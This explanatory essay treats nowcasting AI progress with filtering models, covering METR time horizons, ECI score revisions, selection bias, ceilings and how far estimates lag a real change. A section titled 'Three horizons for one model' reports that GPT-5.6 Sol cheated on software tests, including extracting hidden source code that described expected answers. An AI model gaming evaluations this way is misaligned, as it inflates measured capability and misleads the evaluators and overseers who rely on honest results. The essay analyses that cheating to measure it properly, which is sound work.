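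Suppose an AI company's revenue grows by 10 log points a month (a log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm) until December, and by 16 from January on. The first quarter's growth is

16 × (⅓ + ⅔ + 1) + 10 × (⅔ + ⅓) = 42 log points

The quarterly figure was 30 before the change and is 48 from the second quarter on. In the first quarter it is 42, which reflects only two thirds of the speed-up even though the new pace held for the whole quarter. The approximation introduces little error, since the exact figure is 42.5.

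These weights apply to growth rates. In a model of levels, like the common-trend model above, the logarithm of quarterly revenue depends on average capability over the quarter, so each month has a weight of one third. If capability grows 16 points a year, this average is 2 points below the level on the quarter's last day. At 24 points a year the gap is 3 points, so an analyst who tied revenue to the last day's level would mistake part of a speed-up for weak revenue.

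Companies often report an annualised run rate, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The model should link such a figure to that month alone.

### A design for AI data

The table sketches how five kinds of data could enter one model. Apart from METR's, the delays are assumptions.

| Series | What a value describes | Delay | Link to the hidden level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI scores | A model on its release date | 1 week | Level on that day |
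| METR time horizons | A model on its release date | 2 to 11 weeks | Level on that day, sometimes only as a bound |
| A laboratory's internal index | One month's average | 1 month | Average level in that month |
| One company's revenue | One quarter's total | 6 weeks | Average level in that quarter, after a delay for adoption |
| Repeated staff survey | One week's answers | 2 weeks | Level in that week, plus a bias for repeat respondents |

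The model has a hidden level and rate for every day, so release dates are not rounded to the nearest month. To handle quarterly averages, the analyst adds a running total of the daily levels to the hidden state. The total starts from zero each quarter. On the quarter's last day, the filter divides the total by the number of days and compares the result with the quarter's revenue.

Suppose an analyst runs this model on 15 May. The latest ECI score dates from 23 April, the latest internal index covers March, revenue runs to the end of March and the last survey took place in February. The filter can use all of these even though the series end on different dates. It processes the observations in order of the dates they describe, then projects the level and rate forward to 15 May.

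Repeated interviews can also bias survey data. The Dutch labour survey interviews each household five times, and Schiavoni and colleagues report that first interviews produce systematically higher unemployment estimates than later ones. Some households drop out, the interview method changes after the first round, and people learn which answers make the questionnaire shorter. The Dutch model treats the first interview as correct and estimates a separate bias for each of the others.

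Polls of AI researchers could go wrong in the same way. Suppose first-time respondents say on average that AI makes them 2.4 times as productive, and repeat respondents say 2.0 times. If the share of first-time respondents falls from 50% to 20%, the overall average drops from 2.20 to 2.08, although neither group has changed its answer.

### When the reason for a gap matters

Dropping missing values from the likelihood is correct only if, given the data already in the model, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Statisticians call such data missing at random. A factory survey delayed by a public holiday meets this condition, but missing test results for AI models often don't.

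Testers spend their limited time on models that look important. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and it tends to give priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. This favours strong models. Suppose that models scatter around the frontier's smooth path with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that each extra point of capability doubles the chance of a test. As long as most models go untested, those with a result lie on average

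ln 2 × 1.5² ≈ 1.6 points

above the path. If this selection never changed, it would raise the level and leave the rate alone. But if testers measured every model at the start of a year and became this selective by the end, they would add a false 1.6 points to that year's progress.

Selection can also leave strong models out of the data. METR publishes a result once the model is public and METR has an estimate it has confidence in, and the strongest models are the hardest to measure. In early September 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Developers may also influence what METR publishes. In a post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, but says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

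Data can also be missing for whole companies. Naam relies on OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work because Anthropic has not released equally detailed data. An index of internal data would mostly describe the companies that publish.

A series made up only of records also leaves out failed attempts to beat them. Suppose companies released several flagships in the six months after GPT-5.5 Pro and none beat its score of 161.3. Those failures would be strong evidence of a slowdown, but the filter would still predict a level of 168 because the series would contain no new observations. The model can use this evidence only if the analyst also enters the scores that fell short, using the shortfall equation described earlier.

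Some gaps arise because a company has finished a model but not released it, as with the three Anthropic models whose training, according to The Indian Express, ended between July and October 2026. Every release trails the end of training by some delay, and a change in this delay distorts the rate:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − yearly change in the delay, in years)

If capability at the end of training rises by 15 points a year while the delay before release grows from two months to five over one year, the public sees nine months of progress in that year. The measured rate is then 15 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 11 points a year. If companies later shortened the delay, the measured rate would rise above 15, though the pace of research would not have changed in either case.

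Release dates suit a nowcast of what the public can use, while the end of training suits a nowcast of what laboratories can build. A single model can have several candidate dates. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, Anthropic announced the model in April but gave access only to selected organisations, and METR added the result to the chart on 8 May.

Nowcasters should not fill a gap in one series with an estimate from another. For example, before METR published its result for Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours from the model's general capability scores. This forecast is useful, but a nowcasting model that includes the ECI already makes such a prediction internally, so entering the forecast as data would count the same scores twice.

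A more formal remedy is to add an equation in which a model's chance of being tested depends on its capability. The data can hardly determine how strong this selection effect is, because the untested models' scores are unknown. It is more honest to run the nowcast with no selection, moderate selection and strong selection, and to publish all three rates.

### Floors and ceilings

A test score can also give only an upper or lower bound on a model's capability. Suppose the hypothetical benchmark from the section on scales, with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, has 50 questions. If a model answers none correctly, its score has a logit of minus infinity, which no filter can use. But if its true success rate were above 5.8%, it would get at least one answer right more than 95% of the time. The logit of 5.8% is −2.78, so the model's capability is probably below 2.0 − 2.78 / 4 = 1.30. By the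 same reasoning, the capability of a model that answers all 50 correctly is probably above 2.70.

Models are still at the floor in METR's evaluation-design test, which Newsroom America describes. This result puts an upper limit on their ability but gives no information about how fast they are approaching a first success.

METR's time-horizon estimates have reached the upper limit of what its task suite can measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The limit arises because only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

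METR runs each task six times, but 30 runs on five tasks contain much less information than 30 separate tasks. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we count each of the five tasks once, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With the slope of 0.8 used earlier, that corresponds to a factor of three in the horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, also notes that human times for the long tasks are more often guesses.

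The filter can still use a lower bound. Let the forecast of a model's horizon, in doublings above one hour, be normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. If all we learn is that the true value exceeds b, the new mean is

μ + s × n(a) / (1 − N(a)), with a = (b − μ) / s

where n is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and N is the area to its left. Sixteen hours is four doublings above one hour, so a forecast like Donahue's has μ = 4. If s is 0.8 and the bound is also 4, then a = 0 and

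new mean = 4 + 0.8 × 0.399 / 0.5 = 4.64

which is about 25 hours. The standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.48 doublings, because the bound rules out the lower half of the forecast. The result is no longer normal, but the filter can continue with a normal distribution that has this mean and standard deviation.

The February covariance is 2.17 and the loading is 0.2, so the rate gain is 0.2 × 2.17 / 0.8² = 0.68 points a year per doubling. The bound therefore raises the estimated rate by 0.64 × 0.68 ≈ 0.4 points a year.

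A bound adds more information when it is more surprising. If the forecast had been 8 hours, learning that the horizon exceeds 16 would have raised it to 21 hours. If the forecast had been 32 hours, the same bound would have raised it only to 36. METR's old suite therefore contributes less as models move further past its ceiling. If an analyst entered "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 for several models in a row, progress would appear to have stopped.

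However, METR's interval for Mythos Preview extends well below 16 hours, so a hard bound is too strong. Another option is to treat the interval as an ordinary noisy measurement, centred on 22 hours with a standard deviation of 0.69 doublings. The table compares the options for the same forecast.

| Treatment of the Mythos Preview result | Estimated horizon | Standard deviation (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
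| Ignore it | 16 hours | 0.80 |
| Exactly 16 hours, with an error of 0.3 doublings | 16 hours | 0.28 |
| Certainly above 16 hours | 25 hours | 0.48 |
| Noisy reading with METR's interval | 19 hours | 0.52 |

The second row is the worst choice because it combines a low estimate with false precision. The last row is the most cautious use of the result, although the upper end of METR's interval is based on very few tasks.

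METR's longer tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, should raise the ceiling. Other suites have also reached their ceilings. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's model does without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added 10 artificial ones with longer tasks to get a rough estimate. The post puts the time horizon between 8 minutes and one hour, a range of almost three doublings. A nowcast should use the whole range, since a single figure from the middle would depend heavily on the artificial benchmarks.

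Capped values also occur in the human times behind METR's horizons. A tester who gives up after eight hours would have needed more than eight, but METR averages only the successful attempts on most tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the omission affects the level of the horizons much more than their growth rate. Stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

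Horizons may also be imprecise well below the ceiling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are almost equally hard for AI, and a small error in measured capability can change the estimated horizon a lot. Most of the rise from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes lies in this range, so an analyst should give these early horizons a larger error variance than their position in the middle of the suite would suggest.

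### Three horizons for one model

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left several informative long tasks with no data. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

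Suppose a model honestly solves three of ten long tasks, fails three and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the analyst discards those four tasks and 70% if cheating counts as success.

Discarding attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have solved those tasks about as often as others of similar length. But a model may well cheat most on tasks it cannot solve, in which case discarding these attempts makes it look too capable. Counting them all as failures makes the model look less capable than it is if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly.

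The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about nineteen months of progress at a doubling time of 129 days. If each figure entered the nowcast with the same error as the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, and a rate gain of 0.46, using one instead of the other would change the estimated rate by 2.1 points a year.

One solution is to give each scoring rule a probability. With made-up probabilities of 60% for failure, 30% for discarding and 10% for success, the average horizon is 4.75 doublings above one hour, or about 27 hours. Disagreement between the rules alone gives a standard deviation of 1.6 doublings, and the error in each estimate raises the total above 2. The filter would then give this horizon about a fiftieth of the weight of an ECI score, so it would hardly affect the nowcast.

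The probabilities should come from examining the runs in which the model cheated, to see whether it could have solved the tasks honestly. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but it based this partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. A nowcast already includes much of that evidence, so using METR's judgement to choose among the three figures would count it twice.

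## Revised scores and changed benchmarks

A nowcast of AI progress can change even when no company releases a model, because past scores change when testers correct their methods, replace tasks or refit their indices. Readers who see only the latest nowcast may mistake such a revision for a change in the pace of AI progress.

### Why a nowcast changes

Today's nowcast can differ from yesterday's for three reasons: new observations have arrived, testers have revised old ones, or the analyst has re-estimated the model's parameters, such as the measurement noise. For new observations, the news decomposition gives the effect of each one:

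change in nowcast = sum of (weight × surprise)

A new score changes the estimated rate by the surprise (the innovation) times its weight, which for a single score is the gain. Gemini 3 Pro's score therefore changed the estimated rate by −0.80 × 0.65 = −0.5 points a year.

If several values arrive together, the analyst has to calculate their weights jointly. If a second, equally noisy and independent score for Gemini 3 Pro had come out on the same day, each score would have had a weight of 0.41, because the two scores provide some of the same information.

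O'Keeffe and Petrova used the decomposition to explain a nowcast of −3.16% for annualised US GDP growth in early 2025. Surprisingly high imports in two months accounted for −2.37 percentage points of it, possibly because companies were stockpiling before tariffs took effect. Without those contributions, the nowcast would have been −0.79%. An analyst of AI progress could likewise report the rate with and without a disputed score.

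The simple formula works only if old data and parameters stay the same. Van Rooijen and colleagues assume that nobody revises the data, and they apply the newly estimated parameters to both the old and the new dataset. O'Keeffe and Petrova drop both restrictions by computing four nowcasts:

1. old data and old parameters
2. old data plus the new releases, with old parameters
3. new releases and revised old data, with old parameters
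4. the same data with new parameters

The difference between each nowcast and the next isolates one cause of the change. In the US data, revisions and new parameters had little effect in most periods but mattered during the financial crisis and the pandemic, when the economy was changing fastest. They could also affect an AI nowcast just when people most want to rely on it.

### What a revised score does to the rate

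If Epoch AI later raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by one point, the estimated rate for November 2025 would rise by 0.65 points a year, because the frontier would appear to have climbed faster since August. But the estimate for April 2026 would fall by 0.43 points a year, because growth after November would start from a higher level. The effect changes from positive to negative between December and February.

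The running example used an older Epoch AI table. The September 2026 table gives different scores for the same five models. The weights below show how much the April rate changes when a given model's score rises by one point.

| Model | Older table | September table | Revision | Weight | Effect on April rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 153.06 | −0.37 | −0.43 | +0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | 155.07 | +0.35 | −0.30 | −0.11 |
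| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.85 | 156.22 | +0.37 | 0.12 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | 158.55 | +0.64 | 0.40 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 161.71 | +0.42 | 1.02 | +0.43 |

Together, these revisions raise the April rate by about 0.8 points a year, although none of the scores moved by more than 0.64 points.

Suppose the analyst last updated the nowcast in April, using the older table, and then switches to the September table, which adds Claude Fable 5, a model that scored 162.48 in June. The analyst also lowers the measurement noise from 1.5 to 1.2 to match the scatter of the records in the September table.

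| Step | Change in rate | Rate after the step |
|---|---|---|
| April nowcast, older table | – | 15.7 |
| Revise the five old scores | +0.8 | 16.5 |
| Add Claude Fable 5 | −0.4 | 16.1 |
| Lower the measurement noise | +0.3 | 16.4 |

The estimated rate rises by 0.7 points a year, even though the only new model in the data lowers it. This change is small compared with the 90% interval, which extends almost 6 points either side of the estimate.

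O'Keeffe and Petrova add new releases before they revise old data, and this order affects the result. The older table predicts 162.28 for Claude Fable 5, so its actual score is slightly higher than predicted and raises the rate by 0.2. After the revisions, the prediction is 162.84, and the same score is lower than predicted. An ECI score is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same fit, so the analyst should revise the old scores first.

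### Added information and removed error

Economists distinguish revisions that add information, which they call news, from revisions that remove error, which they call noise. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was about as much as its old tasks could establish. If longer tasks later give an actual figure, that revision will be news, whereas a revision that fixes a mistake in the analysis would be noise.

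Revisions that remove error are partly predictable. Suppose the filter predicts a score of 156 with a standard deviation of 2, and the first published score is 160, with an error that also has a standard deviation of 2. The filter's estimate becomes 158. If the testers later remove the error, the analyst should expect the score to fall by 2 points on average.

To model this, the analyst gives new scores a larger noise variance than settled ones and replaces each first score when its revision comes out. The five ECI revisions above have a typical size of 0.44 points. If treated as independent errors, they would add only 0.2 to the measurement variance of 2.25, so this adjustment hardly matters for the ECI.

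A revision that adds information is unpredictable, because the first value was already the best estimate from the evidence available. Suppose the testers had started from the same prediction of 156, combined it with their raw result of 160, and published 158 with a variance of 2. Nobody should expect this score to fall. But if the analyst enters it as an ordinary measurement, the filter pulls it towards 156 a second time and arrives at 157.3. The analyst can recover the raw result by removing the testers' prior, which has a mean of 156 and a variance of 4:

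raw variance = 1 / (1/2 − 1/4) = 4

raw score = 4 × (158/2 − 156/4) = 160

With these values, the filter gives the correct estimate of 158. The Bayesian version of the ECI may need this treatment for models with few test results, because priors affect their scores most.

Jan Jacobs and Simon van Norden combined both kinds of revision in one state-space model in 2011. Their model drops the usual assumption that the true value becomes known after a few revisions. That assumption could never hold for AI data.

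An analyst can find out which kind of revision a series has by comparing many first scores with the revised scores. If unusually high first scores tend to fall, the revisions are removing error. Five revisions are too few for this test.

### METR's new task suite

Some revisions also change what a series measures. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, often because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

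METR also changed the software that runs the tests. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes after both changes. With the new software and the old tasks, it was 270 minutes, so the software change (with some random variation between runs) lowered the horizon by 0.10 doublings and the new tasks raised it by 0.25.

Other models' time horizons changed more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR's comparison gives old and new values for seven models. In a straight-line fit to their logarithms, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.26 on the new one. Horizons of about an hour stayed roughly the same, shorter ones fell, and most longer ones rose. The new suite therefore spread the estimates further apart, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably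 come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

The revision made progress since 2023 look faster throughout, but it did not make the recent speed-up any larger. The pace since 2024 was 1.52 times the pace since 2023 on the old suite and 1.48 times on the new one. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the faster estimate as the most important news in the update. The estimated pace did rise, but we can infer little about acceleration from it.

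Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable, because METR retested only 14 of 33 models and none from before 2023. To show the trend since 2019, it joined old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new values for later models. GPT-4's horizon fell in the retest while GPT-3.5 kept its old value, so growth now looks slower just before GPT-4 and faster after it. METR notes that the joined trend is slightly less linear.

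Splicing can distort recent rates much more. The table compares GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 109 days later.

| Values used | GPT-5 (minutes) | Opus 4.5 (minutes) | Implied doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the old suite | 138 | 289 | 102 |
| Both from the new suite | 214 | 320 | 188 |
| Old GPT-5, new Opus 4.5 | 138 | 320 | 90 |

Two points make a poor trend in any case, but the spliced pair implies progress twice as fast as the new suite does.

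A dynamic factor model should treat the two suites as separate series, each with its own constant and loading. AI models tested on both suites link the two scales. A single shared AI model is enough to estimate only a constant offset between the scales. Estimating a difference in slope as well requires at least two AI models of different ability, and preferably many more. Because the suites share most of their tasks, the factor model should also allow their errors to be correlated.

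### When revisions fall on the newest models

A revision that grows with the release date changes the rate by its own slope:

new rate = old rate + change in the revision per year

METR's correction of 3 March 2026 mostly affected recent models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the old method penalized steep curves, which made every success curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks used to test a strong model are shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length.

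For example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is

h = 2 × 4^(1/β)

The horizon h is 11.3 hours with a slope β of 0.8 and 14.5 hours with a slope of 0.7. For a weak model, a lower slope reduces h instead, because most of the data lie to the right of its horizon. The penalty therefore made old models look weaker and new ones stronger, and both errors exaggerated growth.

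The correction cut recent time horizons by up to 20%. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours, the figure given in AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*, to 11 hours 59 minutes. In the running example, this lowers the estimated rate by only 0.13 points a year, because METR's interval is wide and the model therefore gives the reading little weight.

A trend line fitted to the horizons alone is more sensitive. A 20% cut is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 doublings. METR's doubling time of 88.6 days since 2024 equals 4.12 doublings a year. If the whole cut built up over one year, 3.80 doublings would remain, and the doubling time would become

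365 / 3.80 = 96 days

Further corrections may go in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length, and that its own guesses have a wider error. The tasks rated longest in the suite are probably shorter than METR thinks, because tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to be rated longest. METR's rough estimate is that correcting for this could reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of 0 to 60%. The effect was small for models before Opus 4.5.

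If a 30% cut also built up over one year, it would lengthen an 88.6-day doubling time to 101 days, and a 60% cut would lengthen it to 130 days. Since this revision is partly predictable, the model can allow for it before METR makes it, by including a bias for horizons near the end of the suite, with a prior mean of about −0.5 doublings and a wide standard deviation. The 80% horizon is a check on this, because the same noise biases it downwards for both old and new models, which affects its growth less.

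Correcting faulty questions can also change recent scores most. Epoch AI has published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. Suppose 10% of the questions on some test have wrong answers in the key, so that even a perfect model scores 90%. A model with a true success rate of 30% then scores 27%, which lowers its logit by 0.15, while a model with a true rate of 90% scores 81%, which lowers its logit by 0.75. On the made-up benchmark with a slope of 4, these drops equal about 3.5 and 18 weeks of progress. Correcting the answer key would therefore raise the estimated growth rate.

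### Refits of the ECI

Refits of the ECI can shift earlier scores by a few points, according to Globaia, even if nobody has corrected a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

If a refit narrows the estimated gap between these two models by 5%, all other distances grow by 5.3%. A rate of 14 points a year becomes 14.7, even though the latest models' test results have not changed.

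This kind of stretch may explain some of the revisions in the September table. Four of the five records after GPT-5 moved 4% to 8% further from 150. But Gemini 3 Pro moved closer to 150, and GPT-4 rose from 125.8 to 126.2, whereas a uniform stretch would have lowered it.

For November 2026, Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 and the frontier a score of 174. Epoch AI's September table lists two versions of GPT-4, with 126.2 for the one from March 2023 and 121.9 for the one from June. Globaia may have used the June score with the March date, which would be a simpler explanation than a refit that lowered GPT-4 by 4 points. Average growth between March 2023 and November 2026 is 13.0 points a year with the higher GPT-4 score and 14.2 with the lower one, so an analyst should check Epoch AI's November table before treating the difference as a revision.

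A revision can also make an index unusable for tracking past progress. Globaia used to chart the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which, like the ECI, combines several tests into one score. Version 5 rescored only the newest models, so Globaia could no longer use the index to show progress since 2023 and switched to the ECI.

### Keeping the old data

An analyst needs copies of the old data to separate these causes. METR provides both versions of its horizons with the raw data and a dated list of updates. But the current chart shows corrected values, so an analyst can reconstruct what an observer knew in February 2026 only with a copy from before 3 March.

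Each time a source changes, the analyst should save the complete table with the download date, the index version and the exact name of every model. The archive should also include the error intervals, since a refit can change them, and the code, priors and noise settings behind each published nowcast figure. These files are small, and they let the analyst rerun the nowcast later with only the data available at the time.

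When a source publishes a new table, the analyst should replace all of that source's scores together. If the source rescores only some models, the analyst should keep the old and new versions separate, as with METR's two suites. A model's first result counts as a new observation even if it arrives months late, and only a change to an existing result counts as a revision.

Each update should include a decomposition like the one for Claude Fable 5, listing the effects of revised scores, new scores and changed settings. It also helps to re-estimate the parameters on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter, and to publish the nowcast under both the old and new settings each time. Otherwise, an analyst could change the noise setting whenever a surprising score arrives and make almost any surprise look large or small.

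## How far the estimate lags a real change

When the pace of AI progress changes, the filter's estimate takes months to catch up because the first few high scores could also be noise. For the two-state trend model, two short formulas give the average delay and the precision of the estimated rate.

### Deriving the delay

Let w be the measurement variance divided by the number of scores per year. With noise of 1.5 points and eight scores a year, w = 2.25 / 8 = 0.28. If scores arrive often, the filter's separate steps merge into a continuous process. The error variances of the level and the rate (V_L and V_r) and their covariance (C) then change at these yearly speeds:

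V_L: 2C − V_L² / w

C: V_r − V_L × C / w

V_r: q − C² / w

The first term in each line is the uncertainty that builds up with time, and the second is the uncertainty that scores remove. Eventually the two balance. Setting each line to zero gives

C = √(q × w)

V_L = √(2 × w × C)

V_r = V_L × C / w = √2 × q^(3/4) × w^(1/4)

To find the delay, suppose the true rate rises by a points a year, every year. For each point by which scores exceed their predictions, the filter raises the estimated rate by C/w a year. It can match the rise only if scores keep exceeding their predictions by a × w/C points. The same surprise also pushes up the estimated level, by V_L/w a year for each point, or a × V_L/C in total. This push has to make up the whole difference between the true rate and the estimated rate, since otherwise the level would fall further and further behind. The estimated rate is therefore a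 × V_L/C too low, which means it is out of date by

delay = V_L / C = √2 × (w / q)^(1/4) years

The estimated rate is a weighted average of past true rates, plus noise, and the delay is the average age of those rates. Engineers call this a low-pass filter because it lets slow changes through and damps fast ones. With q at 25, a pace that swings by 10 points either way over a four-year cycle appears in the estimate as a swing of 9.7 points. If the cycle lasts one year, the estimate swings by only 2.3 points.

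| Rate-shock variance q | Typical change in the rate over a year | Mean delay (months) | Standard deviation of the rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

The two formulas also imply that V_r = q × delay. With q at 25, the nowcast is as uncertain as the estimate of an analyst who knew the exact rate five and a half months ago and has seen no data since.

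Real scores arrive one at a time, so the delay varies a little. With eight evenly spaced scores a year and q at 25, the delay is 4.8 months just after a score arrives and 6.3 months just before the next one.

### Why more data help so little

The delay depends on the fourth root of w. If q stays the same, halving the delay takes sixteen times as many scores, or 128 a year instead of eight. Those extra scores would lower the standard deviation of the rate only from 3.4 to 2.4 points a year. Reducing the noise in each score from 1.5 to 0.375 points would have the same effect.

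The extra scores also shorten the delay less when their errors are correlated. Five equally good indicators would cut it from 5.5 to 3.7 months if their errors were unrelated, but only to 5.0 months with the correlation of 0.6 used earlier.

A noisy series is slow to show a real change on its own, but it can still do so within a year. The horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of 0.95 doublings, or 4.75 ECI points. Eight readings a year with that much noise would give a delay of 9.8 months.

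### A rate that doubles

Suppose the true rate has long been 15 points a year and doubles overnight to 30. After t months, the filter has on average picked up this share of the change:

1 − e^(−u) × (cos u + sin u), with u = t / delay

| Months after the change | q = 4 | q = 25 | q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| 9 | 22.7 | 27.2 | 29.9 |
| 12 | 25.5 | 29.6 | 30.6 |
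| 18 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 30.2 |

The estimate reflects about half the change after one mean delay and 93% after two. It then overshoots by up to 4% of the change because the level estimate is still catching up.

These are averages, and measurement noise scatters individual estimates around them with a standard deviation of 0.9 points a year when q is 4, 1.7 when q is 25 and 2.9 when q is 100. A faster filter, meaning one with a higher q, therefore shows more false changes when the true rate is steady.

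A fast filter also doesn't establish a change any sooner, because a larger q widens the interval as well as moving the estimate faster. With all three settings, the lower end of the average 90% interval rises above 15 points a year between four and a half and five months after the doubling.

Short bursts are hard to measure. If the rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year for six months and then returns to 15, the estimate with q at 25 peaks at 24.5, almost two months after the burst ends.

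If the rate keeps rising, the estimate never catches up. If the rate rises by 5 points a year every year and q is 25, the estimate stays 2.3 points a year too low. If the rate doubles every year, as it might if AI were speeding up its own development, the estimate settles at 73% of the true rate. It would be 22 when the true rate was 30, and 44 when the true rate was 60. The gap in points would keep growing, although the delay in months would stay the same.

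### What happens if q is wrong

Analysts have to choose q without knowing how much the true rate drifts. The error in the estimated rate then has the variance

w / delay³ + ¾ × true q × delay

with the delay in years. The first term comes from measurement noise and the second from changes in the rate that the estimate has not yet caught up with. With the right q, these unabsorbed changes cause three quarters of the variance.

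Suppose the true q is 25. The table compares the actual standard deviation of the error with the one the filter would report, both in points a year.

| Assumed q | Actual standard deviation | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

A moderate mistake in q hardly affects the accuracy of the nowcast, but it makes the stated interval much too narrow or too wide. An analyst can therefore get a usable estimate of the rate without knowing q precisely, but a claim that the rate has definitely changed depends much more on getting q right.

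Setting q to zero is a much worse mistake. The filter then fits one straight line to the whole record, so it reacts more slowly with each new year of data. After a change in the rate, the estimate moves by a share 3f² − 2f³ of that change, where f is the share of the record that comes after it. Suppose the record has two years of scores at a rate of 15 points a year and one year at 30. Then f is one third, the share is 26%, and the estimate would be 18.9 points a year, with a 90% interval of only 18.3 to 19.5. With q at 25, the estimate would be 29.6, give or take 5.6.

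### Why the data often suggest zero drift

The usual way to estimate q is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed scores most probable. For each candidate q, the analyst runs the filter and adds up

−½ × [ln S + innovation² / S]

over all the scores, where S is the expected variance of the innovation. In the running example, which ends with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the sum is −3.99 for q = 0, −4.16 for q = 25 and −4.49 for q = 100. Maximum likelihood therefore returns zero. But the scores are only 1.2 times as probable with no drift as with q at 25, and 1.6 times as probable as with q at 100. Five new scores cannot settle the matter.

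When the true drift is small, maximum likelihood can estimate it as exactly zero, which economists call the pile-up problem. Stock and Watson measured how often this happens in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (1998), using simulations of a drifting growth rate observed with noise. Their measure of drift, λ, is the number of periods times the standard deviation of the drift per period, divided by the standard deviation of the noise per period. For example, λ is 5 over 40 quarters if the rate typically drifts each quarter by an eighth of the quarterly noise.

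| True λ | Maximum likelihood, starting rate estimated | Maximum likelihood, starting rate averaged out | Median-unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Each entry is the share of simulations in which the method found no drift. With λ at 5, the first version of maximum likelihood missed the drift in about two-thirds of simulations. According to Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a software guide to replicating the article, the likelihood can even peak at a negative variance, an impossible value.

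The last column uses Stock and Watson's own method. The analyst first fits a constant growth rate and computes a statistic that tests whether the rate changed, such as how much the fit improves if the rate can change once, at the date that fits best. The analyst then simulates data with different amounts of drift and finds the statistic's median for each. The estimate is the drift whose median matches the statistic from the real data, so it is too high about as often as it is too low. If the statistic is below its median for zero drift, the estimate is zero.

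For US output per head, maximum likelihood implied little or no change in trend growth since the 1950s, while the largest median-unbiased estimate implied that annual trend growth had fallen by 0.9 percentage points.

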